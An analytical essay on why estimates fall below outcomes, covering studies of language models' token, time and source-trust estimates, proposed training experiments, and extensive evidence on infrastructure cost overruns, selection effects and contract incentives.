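The data on language models' own estimates include both an estimate E and an outcome Y, and Y tends to be larger, as it does with theses and opera houses. Lin and colleagues mainly report how often the estimates were low, not how low they were, so their results don't give an overrun ratio.

An estimate can be too low most of the time because it reports the most likely outcome. Suppose a task uses 1,000 tokens if the first attempt works, which happens 40% of the time, 2,000 if it takes one retry (30%) and 4,000 if it takes several (30%). The most likely figure is 1,000, but that estimate is too low in 60% of runs, and the average run uses 2,200. A planner who takes the inside view makes much the same mistake. A model could make it by reasoning from a plan, even if its training data contained no dishonest budgets.

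Strategic records are also an unlikely source for these numbers. People don't submit bids to solve box-pushing puzzles, and they have written hardly anything about how many tokens a solution takes. A model might have learned a general tendency to give low figures from other kinds of estimates and applied it here, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Running times

Models' estimates of their own running time can also be too long. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, then timed them. The tasks ranged from writing a "hello world" program to building a tool that searches text for patterns.

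GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The averages were 7.0 and 4.4, which the paper summarises as an overestimate of 4 to 7 times. Two smaller open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, had median ratios of 0.55 and 0.78, so their estimates were typically too low. Their estimates also had no significant correlation with the actual times, while GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.55.

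The overestimates by GPT-5 and GPT-4o are consistent with the idea that models copy optimistic human estimates, if the copied durations describe how long people take. Documents often state how long a person takes to write a summary or fix a bug, but rarely how long a given model takes on a given computer. Suppose people typically say that a job takes 60 seconds when it takes them 90. A model that repeats "60 seconds" and then finishes in 10 has overestimated its own time sixfold, even though the figure was optimistic for people.

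Other results in the paper fit this explanation. Garikaparthi reports that the models often predicted minutes for tasks that took seconds. GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 at the lowest reasoning effort to 3.8 at the highest, which he attributes to the work taking longer and so coming closer to a guess based on human speed. He also assembled 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder finished sooner. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two pairs, which suggests that it judged by how hard the tasks looked.

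The data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Garikaparthi didn't ask the models how long a person would need, which would have allowed a direct comparison. The explanation also doesn't account for all his results. In six longer tasks with tools, GPT-5 overestimated every time, by factors of 6 to 26, but GPT-4o underestimated three of the four tasks that took it about ten minutes.

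Together, the budget and time results show that a model can underestimate how many tokens it will use and overestimate how many seconds it will take. It makes more sense to ask what information the model had for each kind of estimate than to attribute both errors to a single trait of optimism.

### Whether models discount interested sources

A model trained on many slanted estimates could still give sound answers if it accounted for the writers' motives. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this with statements in a prompt.

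They compared the models with a formula for a rational listener. In it, a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

joint reward = λ × listener's gain + (1 − λ) × speaker's gain

where λ runs from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely generous one. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation. If a selfish speaker earns $1,000 for recommending a product, the recommendation reveals little about the product, because the speaker would have made it anyway. An applicant's cost estimate in a competition for grants is in much the same position.

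The controlled tests used short vignettes about finance, real estate and medicine that described who was making a recommendation, such as a stranger or a friend, and what that person stood to earn. The models rated how trustworthy the speaker was, how attractive the payment was and how good the product was. Wu and colleagues then used the formula to predict each model's product ratings from its own ratings of trust and payment. For four leading models of the time, the predicted and actual ratings were highly correlated: 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The correlations were lower for models trained to reason at length, from 0.72 for o3-mini down to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

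The researchers then took transcripts of 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names and asked three of the models for the same kinds of rating. The correlations fell to between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised them, but only to between 0.03 and 0.31. With that instruction, the formula generally fitted better for short transcripts than for long ones.

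A funding application has more in common with the sponsored segment than with the vignette. It is long and mostly about the merits of the project, and it rarely includes a sentence on what the author stands to gain. The low correlations show that a model's opinion of a product didn't follow from its opinion of the seller. They don't prove that the models were gullible, because a model that distrusted every advertisement equally could produce the same result. The models are also old, and newer ones may do better.

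Stock analysts have a well-known tendency to be too positive, partly because their employers may want business from the companies they cover. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) gave 19 models 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance and asked for the models' own ratings. The analysts' ratings were bullish in 72% of the reports and bearish in only 0.3%. Each report came in three versions: as published, without the opening sentence that gives the analyst's rating, and with a false rating in that sentence.

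The results are rates of agreement, not correlations. The model labeled GPT-5 matched the analyst's rating in 94.6% of the original reports and 87.4% of those without the opening sentence. The rest of the report still conveys the analyst's view, so the second figure doesn't prove that the model judged independently. When a report contained a false rating, GPT-5 adopted it in 33.5% of cases and GPT-4 in 48.8%. Across all the models, this rate ranged from 11% to 60%.

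Coincidence could explain some of those matches, because a model might disagree with the analyst and happen to prefer the false rating, but it can't explain most of the 33.5%. GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating. One sentence often outweighed about 4,000 tokens of analysis that pointed to a different rating.

Following the analysts had little effect on GPT-5's accuracy, at least by the test Hu and Zhao used. They sorted the stocks by later returns and labelled about 30% bullish, 40% neutral and 30% bearish. Analysts matched these labels 33.1% of the time. GPT-5 matched them 33.0% of the time with the analyst's rating and 33.6% without it. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 40%. The sorting rule also set the share of bullish stocks at about 30%, so the gap between 72% and 30% doesn't measure how optimistic the analysts were.

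A model can check whether a source's numbers make sense, whatever the source's motives. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models often don't do this even when they can. In one scenario, an analyst claims a customer retention rate with a margin of error more than 50 times too narrow for a sample of 2,400. Six models identified this flaw at least 95% of the time when they were shown the claim by itself and told to review the statistics. When the claim appeared in a workplace discussion with three other sources, the models mostly did not flag it. Across three such scenarios, impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Telling the models to verify the numbers made several of them more suspicious of valid statistics as well as impossible ones.

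This matters for estimates because strategically optimistic figures often look rigorous. A model may give weight to a cost plan that has a method section and figures to the nearest thousand, even though it would have found the problem if asked to look.

All these experiments concern sources the model reads while answering, not documents it is trained on. In training, the model learns to predict each document as written, so correcting an applicant's figure would only raise its loss.

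### Do the estimates come from strategic records?

None of the studies above compares a model's cost estimates for real bridges, software systems or public programmes with the final costs, so they can't show directly that a model has learned the optimism of bids and budgets in its training data. They do show biases that such learning might explain, but each bias has other possible causes.

Post-training is the best documented of these. It shifted the scores of Qwen and Llama models in opposite directions, and the shifts were larger than most finished chat models' scores. If raters prefer encouraging answers, a developer could produce an optimistic chatbot even from a base model trained only on audits.

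It is harder to tell whether a model is imitating honest people or strategic ones. A model that learned from sincere predictions like those of the Waterloo students would also give low estimates, so its estimates alone wouldn't be enough to tell.

Models can make errors because estimating is hard, even without imitating optimistic estimates. As in the retries example, a model that reports the most likely case will usually guess too low. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models were more optimistic on the same tasks, which fits the idea that they misjudge their own abilities. It is less obvious why weaker models would have learned more optimism from dishonest budgets.

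There is also evidence that models' overconfidence isn't just a copy of people's. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five older models newly generated yes-or-no reasoning problems and asked how likely their answers were to be right. People overestimated by 4% on average and the models by 20% to 60%. As they grew less sure, people became better calibrated, while most of the models became worse calibrated. If the models had only absorbed human overconfidence from text, one might expect their overestimates to be closer to people's. Sun and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which training on biased data makes an algorithm less biased towards the group concerned, but they knew of no formal results for language models trained on such data.

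The training objective still gives reason to expect language models to inherit the optimism in applicants' figures, but existing measurements are too indirect to show how much of it appears in the models' ordinary answers.

### Training matched models on estimates and outcomes

Researchers could settle part of this question with an experiment on finished projects that have both a recorded estimate E and an outcome Y, for the same scope and in the same year's prices. They would train one copy of a base model to predict E from a project's description and another copy to predict Y, keeping everything else identical, including the descriptions, their order and the amount of training. They would then ask both copies about later projects that neither has seen.

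A natural measure is the share of the records' slant that the copy trained on estimates takes on:

share inherited = log(prediction of the Y copy / prediction of the E copy) / log(Y/E)

Suppose typical projects in the test set were estimated at 80 and cost 100. If the Y copy predicts 99 and the E copy predicts 82, the share is log(99/82) / log(100/80), or about 0.84. A share of 0 would mean the choice of target made no difference.

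The E copy would very likely give lower numbers on projects much like its training examples, since it was trained to do so. Researchers could learn more by putting both copies through the same post-training and measuring how much of the gap remains, or by training on road budgets and asking about software schedules. The second test would show whether the model has learned facts about road budgets or a general habit of guessing low.

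The comparison wouldn't separate strategy from honest error, because E contains both. To separate them, researchers could introduce the misstatement themselves. They could start from outcomes, lower the figure by 20% for every project whose description mentions competition for funds, and train a third copy on the result. Any extra gap for those projects would then come from a known rule.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares matched models trained on misstated estimates with ones trained on outcomes. The closest is *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), which tuned two 14-billion-parameter models on the outcomes of forecasting questions and a control copy of each on randomised outcomes. On 2,300 test questions, the models tuned on real outcomes were significantly more accurate than the controls. This shows that correct labels are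 better training data than meaningless ones, but strategic estimates are a harder case because they contain real information about the project as well as a slant.

*Future-as-Label* (2026) compares a model trained on outcomes with models without that training, and *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) trains a model to remove known errors from its forecasts of investment returns. Neither appears to include the other half of the comparison, a copy trained on recorded estimates.

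### Changing only the incentive

The matched experiment would show what training on estimates can do to a model, but not what has already happened to the chatbots people use, whose training data is mostly secret. Researchers can test those chatbots by keeping a project's facts fixed and changing only the cue about who is writing and why.

In the simplest version, the model completes the same description of a bridge three times: as a contractor's bid, as a final audit, and as an answer to a plain question about what the bridge will cost. A well-informed model should give different figures for the bid and the audit, because final costs often exceed bids. The plain answer shows how optimistic the model's own estimate is. If the model gives 80 for the bid, 100 for the audit and 85 for the plain question, its own estimate is three-quarters of the way from the audit figure to the bid, even though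 it can produce the higher figure when asked for an audit.

In a stricter version, researchers ask for the final cost every time and change only the incentive. They tell the model in one prompt that the project is competing with 40 others for a grant, and in the other that the ministry has already committed the money. If the forecast is lower when there is competition, the model may have learned to lower its estimates when applicants would. It may also have learned that competing projects really are cheaper, so the researchers would need to compare the drop with the actual final costs of both kinds of project.

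Running this version again with the applicant's own estimate in the prompt, say 80, can show whether a model allows for applicants' motives or only imitates them. A reader who allows for motives would estimate higher when there is competition, perhaps 105, and stay closer to 80 when the money is safe. A model that only imitates applicants has no reason to make that adjustment. The two habits predict movements in opposite directions, though if a model does some of both, its estimates might not move.

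An experiment in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) shows models the same number twice, once as the output of a random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable source, and measures how far each version shifts their answers. Replacing "reliable source" with "applicant" and "auditor" would make it a test of incentives.

The test needs to control for wording, because adding a single sentence moved the answers by 7 to 15 points in Cho and Koshiyama's scenarios. Some prompts should include an extra sentence unrelated to incentives, to show how much the answers vary anyway. The projects should be invented, or should have finished after the model's training data ends, so that the model can't recall the real cost. Where a developer has published both the base and chat versions of a model, testing both would show whether the effect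 existed before post-training or appeared during it.

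## Pairing estimates with outcomes and finding why they differ

Few offices keep a table that puts each estimate next to its outcome. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) spent four years building one for transport projects, as they describe in *Cost Underestimation in Public Works Projects*. They found cost data for 343 projects and rejected 85, in some cases because they couldn't establish what the figures included or which year's prices the figures were in. Governments budget by the year, so adding up the cost of a bridge that took ten years to build can mean searching ten years of accounts.

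### Building the record

Suppose a city proposed a bridge in 2010 at 60 million, decided in 2014 to build it at 80 million and awarded the contract in 2016 at 95 million. The city had paid 120 million by the time the bridge opened. Construction prices rose 20% between 2014 and the time of payment, so the bill was 100 million in 2014 prices. Of that, 8 million went on a cycle path that the council added after the decision to build.

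| Comparison | Calculation | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Final bill and first proposal | 120/60 | 2.00 |
| Final bill and decision to build | 120/80 | 1.50 |
| Final bill and contract award | 120/95 | 1.26 |
| Final bill and decision to build, both in 2014 prices | 100/80 | 1.25 |
| The same, without the cycle path | 92/80 | 1.15 |

The same bridge could enter a dataset as costing twice its estimate or 15% more, depending on which estimate is the baseline. The safest practice is to record every estimate with its date and the decision it was for, and to pick the baseline by a rule fixed in advance, such as using the figure in the document the council voted on. Without a rule, whoever supplies the data can choose the baseline, and Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl suspected that managers answering questionnaires sometimes pick the pair of figures that makes their project look best.

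The baseline also has to match the model's intended use. If a ministry applied the contract-award ratio of 1.26 to the first proposal of 60 million, it would forecast about 76 million for a bridge that cost 120 million.

Putting estimates and outcomes in the same year's prices requires a price index, and the choice of index affects the measured overrun. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) adjusts Swedish estimates with a construction-cost index that rose 15% between the national plans of 2018 and 2022, while general prices rose 7%. A project whose cost grew by 15% over that period shows no overrun under the construction-cost index but an overrun of about 7% under the general one. The construction-cost index is fairer to the estimator, who couldn't control construction prices, while the general index is closer to what the taxpayer experienced. Keeping the original amounts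 and payment dates allows either calculation later.

Scope changes are harder to handle. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, reviews of large projects repeatedly attribute overruns to design changes, added scope and rising prices. Eliasson reports that Swedish planning documents at best list what planners added or removed, and rarely include the costs. Without those costs, nobody can calculate the last row of the table.

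Subtracting the cost of every addition would be a mistake too, because some additions were necessary from the start. *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns* (Andalib and Mills, 2026) retells the case of the Oslo Opera House, whose first estimate left out the redesign of the surrounding roads. The roads became a separate project and cost more than the opera house. If a researcher treats them as a change of scope, the overrun ratio won't reflect the largest omission in the estimate. A useful log therefore gives the date and cost of each change, who asked for it, and whether a competent planner could have seen at the baseline that the project would need it. The log should also include cuts, because a railway that drops two stations to stay within budget has a ratio of 1.0 only because it delivered less than planned.

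The record also needs columns for who wrote the estimate, who employed them, how the project got its money, how many rivals it had and who would pay for an overrun. Without these columns, nobody can check later whether the ratio depends on what the author stood to gain.

Then there are the projects without a final cost. It is tempting to delete them, but each group is missing for a reason:

- **Unfinished projects.** Suppose a city started ten projects in the same year. The six that have finished cost 1.1 times their estimates, and the four still under construction will end up at 1.6. The finished ones alone give an average of 1.1, but the true figure is 1.3. Entering the money spent so far as if it were the outcome would make the average lower still.
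- **Cancelled projects.** The British government launched a computer programme for the National Health Service in 2002. Ansar and Flyvbjerg (2022), in *How to Solve Big Problems*, report that its budget had grown from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion by 2011, when the government decided to dismantle it. That is a ratio of 5.4 for a system that was never completed. Among nineteen projects with a ratio of 1.2, this one would raise the average to 1.4, and a list of completed projects would leave it out.
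- **Losing proposals.** These never get an outcome, but they show what the winner was competing with, which matters for the selection effect below.

Such rows should stay in the table with a label that gives their status. The statistical methods for using them come later.

Guessing the missing values is no better than deleting the rows. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) criticises the Grattan Institute, a think tank, for guessing in a study of Australian projects. The institute had no data on early costs for 68% of the projects and assumed that these had no early overrun. If costs in the other 32% had grown by 30% on average early on, that assumption would have reduced the average early overrun across all projects to less than 10%. The institute also removed 56 of the 542 projects in its larger dataset because their overruns were too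 high, and its researchers acknowledged that overruns might be larger than they claimed.

### The inference from overruns to lying

The 258 projects that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl kept came from 20 countries, finished between 1927 and 1998, and were worth about 90 billion dollars. They used the budget at the decision to build as the baseline. If that was missing, they used the closest available estimate, usually a later one. All costs were in constant prices.

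On average, the projects cost 28% more than estimated, and 86% exceeded their estimates. The 58 rail projects had the largest average overrun, 44.7%, followed by 33.8% for the 33 bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for the 167 roads. Overruns varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of 62 percentage points for bridges and tunnels.

The researchers also tested whether estimates had improved over time. They knew the year of the decision for only 111 projects, and among these they found no significant relationship between that year and the overrun (p = 0.22). The result was similar for the year of completion, which they knew for 246 projects (p = 0.28). They concluded that estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years. A more cautious conclusion is that the data show no clear trend, since a test on 111 widely scattered values could easily miss a modest one.

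From these results they argued by elimination that the estimates were mostly lies. If poor data or the difficulty of prediction were the cause, estimates would be too high about as often as too low, and they would improve as methods did, but neither was true. Sincere optimism could explain why the errors all lean one way, but they found it implausible that a whole profession would fail to learn from experience for decades. That left economic and political motives. A low estimate helps a project get approved, and its author is rarely punished when the project costs more than estimated. This explanation agreed with Martin Wachs's interviews, in which American planners admitted to adjusting forecasts until their superiors were satisfied.

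The researchers state this conclusion bluntly in the abstract, but later write that "we do not claim with this article to have provided final proof." They think proof would require interviewing or surveying many forecasters and promoters about their intentions. Wachs had done this for a small sample and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

The weakest step is ruling out optimism. The planning fallacy can persist even in people who know how earlier projects went. Estimators of large projects also get poor feedback, because by the time a tunnel opens, the person who priced it may have retired. Flyvbjerg now gives psychology a larger role. In the 2018 paper, he and his co-authors say the root cause of overruns is human bias, both "psychological and political", and stress that delusion and deception can occur in the same project.

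### The case against

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) attack nearly every part of the 2002 study. Their language is harsh, but several objections are serious. Forster (2018) quotes them at length in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui first object to using the estimate made when a government decides to build as the baseline. At that point, the design may be little more than a line on a map, and no international standard determines how detailed the estimate has to be. Over the following years, engineers study the ground, residents object, and the law on noise or safety changes. The project that opens is different from the one in the estimate, so the ratio of final cost to estimated cost mixes forecasting error with decisions to build something else. They prefer to start from the budget at contract award,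 when the design is mostly settled.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl also used whatever projects had data, and their 258 projects are a tiny share of what the world built in that time. The projects span most of a century and many legal systems, so "the decision to build" may not mean the same thing for all of them. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui contrast the study with the Grattan Institute's work in Australia, where 66% of projects came in on or under budget.

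Their most important objection is to the inference, which they argue relies on a false choice between error and lie. A project can also cost more than planned because its owners knowingly changed it. A lie also needs a motive, and the 2002 study never examined the motives behind the estimates in its sample. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui accept that deception and unjustified optimism influence some estimates, but they deny that anyone has shown these to be the main explanation.

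Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the right baseline depends on the question. The estimate at contract award is appropriate for judging a contractor, but they wanted to know whether politicians had good information when they approved a project, and an estimate written after approval can't show that. This seems right, and it means that neither side's baseline is correct for every question.

They also point out that the 2002 paper had already said its sample was probably unrepresentative. They think the sample understates overruns, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of failures have reason to hide theirs. That is plausible, but the sample could also overstate overruns if researchers and auditors prefer to study projects that went wrong. Their evidence on late baselines is stronger. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian transport projects measured overruns from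 contract award and found them in 55 of the projects.

They reply that scope changes cause overruns but aren't the root cause, because planners know that changes are likely and repeatedly leave them out of their estimates. This is a good argument for a forecaster, who can't predict which changes a particular railway will need but can estimate from past railways roughly how much such changes add. It doesn't establish deception, though, since a planner can leave out likely changes through optimism or because the rules require estimates to cover only the approved design.

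### Estimates at the final decision in Sweden and Norway

More recent Scandinavian data show how much the measured overrun depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. In Sweden, a large road or railway first enters a twelve-year national plan and then passes through further government decisions before construction. Eliasson followed the estimates for 292 projects through successive plans. On average, a project's estimated cost rose by almost 60% between its first appearance in the plan and the point when it was ready to start. Eliasson also compared the final costs of 276 projects completed between 2004 and 2022 with the estimates at the last decision before construction. The average overrun was 4% and the median was 1%.

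Chapman, who also studied Swedish projects, puts the typical cost overrun on roads at 2.7% and questions the claim that optimism and misrepresentation are endemic. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Large and systematic cost increases in government infrastructure investments* (2021) concludes that the country's Transport Administration systematically underestimates costs. Both findings can be true if early estimates are much too low and late ones are about right.

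It is less clear which of these decisions is the real one. Formally, the government can cancel a project until the last moment, but Eliasson and the auditors agree that it rarely does. If a project is effectively certain once it enters the plan, politicians are choosing based on the early estimate, and an accurate final estimate comes too late to help them. Flyvbjerg and colleagues likewise say, in a footnote to their reply, that overruns are typically larger when measured from the real decision instead of the formal one.

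The cost of a typical Swedish project also rose by much less than the average of almost 60%. About 30% of projects didn't become more expensive, and half rose by 20% or less. A minority with enormous increases pulled up the average. The most common change was close to zero, which suggests to Eliasson that early estimates reflect the most likely cost. Such an estimate can be sincere and still be too low on average, as when a language model bases its estimate on its first attempt succeeding.

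Since 2000, Norway has required outside experts to check the estimates for large government projects. Welde and Klakegg (2022), in *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance*, found that only about 25% of 96 such projects went over budget. In the estimating method, which Andalib and Mills describe, a team divides the cost into 8 to 12 categories, gives each a low, likely and high value, and then keeps refining the items that contribute most to the uncertainty.

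Whether projects appear to run over or under their estimates can depend on which estimate a dataset records. *State of Norwegian Projects 2025* (2025), from the Norwegian research programme Concept, reports that projects cost on average 4.4% more than the estimate meant to have an even chance of being exceeded, but 4.8% less than the budget, which includes a reserve for surprises. A dataset with a single "estimate" column could therefore make Norwegian planners look either slightly too optimistic or slightly too cautious.

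Good results on cost don't guarantee good results on time. In *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024), a study of 111 Norwegian projects, the average project finished 5% under budget but ten months late.

The Norwegian figures also start after most of the planning. Andalib and Mills cite a study of 12 Norwegian projects chosen for their exceptional cost growth. Estimates for these projects rose by about 350% on average before approval and by about 45% during construction. One project began as the renovation of an old ski jump and became two new jumps and a large arena.

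### Overruns from honest bids

A simple auction shows how large the selection effect can be. Suppose five firms estimate the cost of a job that will cost 100 whoever does it. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. Each firm bids its estimate, and the buyer takes the lowest bid.

For five draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the smallest is −1.163. The expected lowest bid is therefore

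100 − 1.163 × 10 = 88.4

and the job costs about 13% more than the winning bid. The winner was honest, so H equals E, and the whole overrun falls in Y/H. The buyer will also see overruns nearly every time. The lowest bid is 100 or more only if all five are, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so 97% of jobs go over.

More bidders or larger errors make the problem worse. The expected lowest bid is 84.6 with ten bidders, and 76.7 with five bidders and a standard deviation of 20.

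Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove a more general version of this result. Even if forecasts are correct on average across all candidate projects, the projects that go ahead will turn out worse than forecast on average if a better forecast makes a project more likely to go ahead. This holds even when the projects differ and the choice depends on more than the forecast. Stricter selection widens the gap, because a project then needs a more favorable forecast error to pass. Selection is still worthwhile, since the chosen projects are better on average than the rejected ones, though by less than forecast.

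This undermines the argument that honest errors would be spread evenly around zero, because that would be true of all the estimates made but not of the winning ones alone. It may also explain the puzzle about learning. An honest estimator whose winning bids are too low and losing bids too high is right on average and has no bias to correct, yet the buyer will keep finding overruns in its files as long as it keeps choosing low bids.

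The effect could be large enough to match the 2002 results. With three honest bidders, 87.5% of jobs would exceed their estimates, which is close to the 86% that Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl found. If the errors had a standard deviation of about 22% of the true cost, the average overrun would be about 28%, as in their data. This is only an illustration, because governments don't choose railways by taking the lowest of three guesses at the same cost. Selection is weaker when a minister wants a particular line whatever the price. Eliasson and Fosgerau also say there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, and don't claim that selection explains everything. They had no data on the outcomes of rejected projects, so they illustrated the effect by adding simulated errors to a list of 461 Swedish proposals.

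### Telling the causes apart

In its 1987 prospectus, the company behind the Channel Tunnel told investors that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. As with the Sydney Opera House, those figures fit either a sincere forecast or a dishonest one. Records of a thousand other tunnels wouldn't show whether the forecast was sincere, because each project adds one ratio, Y/E, and one more unknown, H. The size, direction and 70-year persistence of the overruns are all features of Y/E, so they can make sincerity or deceit more plausible but can't rule out either.

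Many studies instead ask people what caused the overruns. Of the 108 studies that Andalib and Mills reviewed in depth, 66 relied on questionnaires or interviews in which participants mostly rated the importance of possible causes. Memories are unreliable, and contractors have an incentive to blame the client's changes.

Better evidence comes from comparisons in which the possible causes predict different results.

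| Comparison | If authors misstate | If authors are sincerely optimistic | If buyers select low estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive and assured funding | Larger overruns with competition | Little difference | Larger overruns with competition |
| Private and published estimates | Private cost is higher | No difference | No difference |
| All bids and the actual cost | Average bid too low | Average bid too low | Average bid about right |
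| Before and after a penalty for low estimates | Overruns shrink | Little change | Little change |

**Incentives.** Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl suggested incentives as a possible reason that roads had smaller overruns than rail, but called this speculation. Most American highway money reaches the states by formula, so a highway department has less reason to understate costs than a city competing for a rail grant. Railways are also more complicated than roads, so a better test would compare similar roads with different kinds of funding. Even then, competition gives the funder more proposals to choose from, so larger overruns on competitively funded roads could come from selection rather than deliberate understatement.

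The Swedish data partly test the misstatement theory. Eliasson, who is affiliated with both the Transport Administration and a university, argues that the agency has no particular reason to understate the cost of individual projects, because its budget depends on the total national grant. Its early estimates were still far too low on average, which is evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which the office that produces the estimate benefits from it. But municipalities and other beneficiaries gain from a low estimate, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

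A private estimate in an internal forecast, a risk register or an email to a colleague can supply the missing H. If a department's engineers expected 100 and the minister announced 80 on the same day, for the same scope and in the same prices, H/E is 1.25. Such documents usually come to light through inquiries and lawsuits, which tend to follow disasters, so they can't be used to measure how common the practice is. Sponsors who stand to gain from a low number can also talk themselves into believing it. Their private and published figures would then agree, even though their optimism would still grow with the reward.

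Losing bids help separate the error that bidders share from the effect of selecting the lowest bid. Suppose five firms bid 78, 84, 90, 95 and 103 for a job that ends up costing 100. The lowest bid is 22 too low, and the average bid is 10 too low. So about 10 of the 22 is shared error, and the other 12 comes from selecting the lowest bid. One job isn't enough to go on, but repeating this over hundreds of jobs gives a reasonable estimate of the selection effect. The method works best when all the firms would face similar costs. If the winner has lower costs because it owns a quarry next door, its low bid isn't an error. The shared error could be optimism or misstatement, and the bids alone aren't enough to tell which.

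Eliasson and Fosgerau propose another test, which needs data only on completed projects. Under certain assumptions, selection implies that forecasts were most inflated for the projects that turned out worst. But a sponsor with a poor project also has the most reason to exaggerate, so misstatement could produce the same pattern.

**Changes in rules.** When a government changes the rules on a known date, researchers can compare estimates from before and after. Odeck, Welde and Volden (2015) did this for Norwegian roads in *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns*. They concluded that outside checks were reducing overruns, and found that the external consultants' estimates were more accurate than the road authorities' own.

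This is good evidence that the checks worked, but it doesn't show why. A consultant with no stake in the road might catch a deliberate understatement, correct a sincere mistake, or use a better method. To isolate deliberate misstatement, a government would have to change only the author's incentives, not the estimating method, for example by making the sponsor pay part of any overrun. It would also help to compare similar projects that the new rule doesn't cover, because overruns might have fallen anyway.

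### A game between a bidder and a government

*Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game* (Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham, 2013) uses a simple model to work out how a change of rules could affect bids. In a signalling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and another player sees only the message and has to act on it. Here, a contractor knows whether it can build a road cheaply. It sends a low or a high bid, which the government accepts or rejects.

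Suppose the low bid is 100 and the high bid is 140. Half of contractors can build the road for 100, and the rest can build it for 140. The road is worth 130 to the government, which pays for any overrun. Winning is worth 5 to any contractor because of the reputation it brings.

The government can't tell the two types of contractor apart. If both bid low, accepting gives it an expected gain of 130 − 100 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so it accepts. It rejects high bids, because paying 140 for a road worth 130 would lose it 10. A contractor who can't do the work for 100 therefore gets 5 by bidding low and nothing by bidding high. Everyone bids low, which economists call a pooling equilibrium, so the bid carries no information about the contractor. Half the roads cost 40% more than the bid, even though both sides acted sensibly.

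If the contractor must pay a share f of the overrun, the low bid is worth 5 − 40f to a contractor who can't build the road for 100. This is negative when f is more than one eighth. With a share of a quarter, that contractor would lose 5 by winning, so it stops bidding low. Only contractors who can keep to a low bid then make one, and the overruns disappear. With a share of a tenth, the low bid would still be worth 1 to a contractor who can't keep to it, so the overruns would continue.

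The other remedy Cantarelli and colleagues consider is a benchmark, a record of how contractors performed on earlier jobs. The government can use it to reject low bids from firms with poor records, although it will sometimes misjudge a firm, and firms may respond by hiding information.

A contractor who carries too much of the risk may skimp on quality to stay within the budget, or submit an unrealistically high bid to be safe. The model shows that the amount of misstatement in a bid can depend on a clause in the contract, but with only two prices and two types of contractor, it can't show how common bluffing is.

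### Estimates that lean the other way

An unrealistically high bid is an example of padding. A manager who expects to spend 100 may ask for 120 because going over brings a reprimand and coming in under brings praise. Another may ask for 120 because the finance office always cuts requests by a sixth. In both cases H/E is below 1. Eliasson cites research on Italian infrastructure which found that contracting authorities tended to overestimate what projects would need, possibly because they feared overruns. Large overruns still occurred during construction, and he suggests that generous reserves may have left room for opportunism.

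Sales targets can also be too cautious. A salesperson who expects to sell 100 units and earns a bonus for beating the target has a reason to forecast 80. If sales come to 100, Y/E is 1.25, which means the estimate was too pessimistic, whereas the same ratio for a cost would mean it was too optimistic. A dataset that mixes costs and benefits therefore needs a column identifying each estimate as one or the other. Researchers also need to measure the direction of the bias for each kind of estimate, because adding 25% to every budget would make padded budgets less accurate.

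Padding can also be hard to see, because an estimate can influence the outcome. Eliasson observes that project managers tend to treat the first estimate as an allowance and have little reason to look for savings while they are below it. If a manager gets 120 for work that needed 100 and spends all of it, the record shows a perfect forecast. Some officials Wachs interviewed used the same logic in reverse, saying they had deliberately kept estimates low to stop contractors from wasting public money.

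### Why the cause matters to a modeller

A model can predict outcomes from estimates without including the reasons they differ, as long as those reasons stay the same. In the signalling game, the average overrun under the old rules was 20%, so a modeller would learn to multiply low bids by 1.2. After the government makes contractors pay a quarter of any overrun, a low bid of 100 leads to a cost of 100, but the model still forecasts 120, even though nothing about road building has changed. More data from the old period would only make the estimate of the outdated correction more precise.

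If the overruns came from sincere optimism instead, the new clause would make little difference and the old correction would still be roughly right. If they came from selection, the correction would depend on how many estimates the buyer chose from. In the earlier example with honest bidders, increasing the number of estimates from five to ten raises the correction from about 1.13 to 1.18, even if every firm estimates as before.

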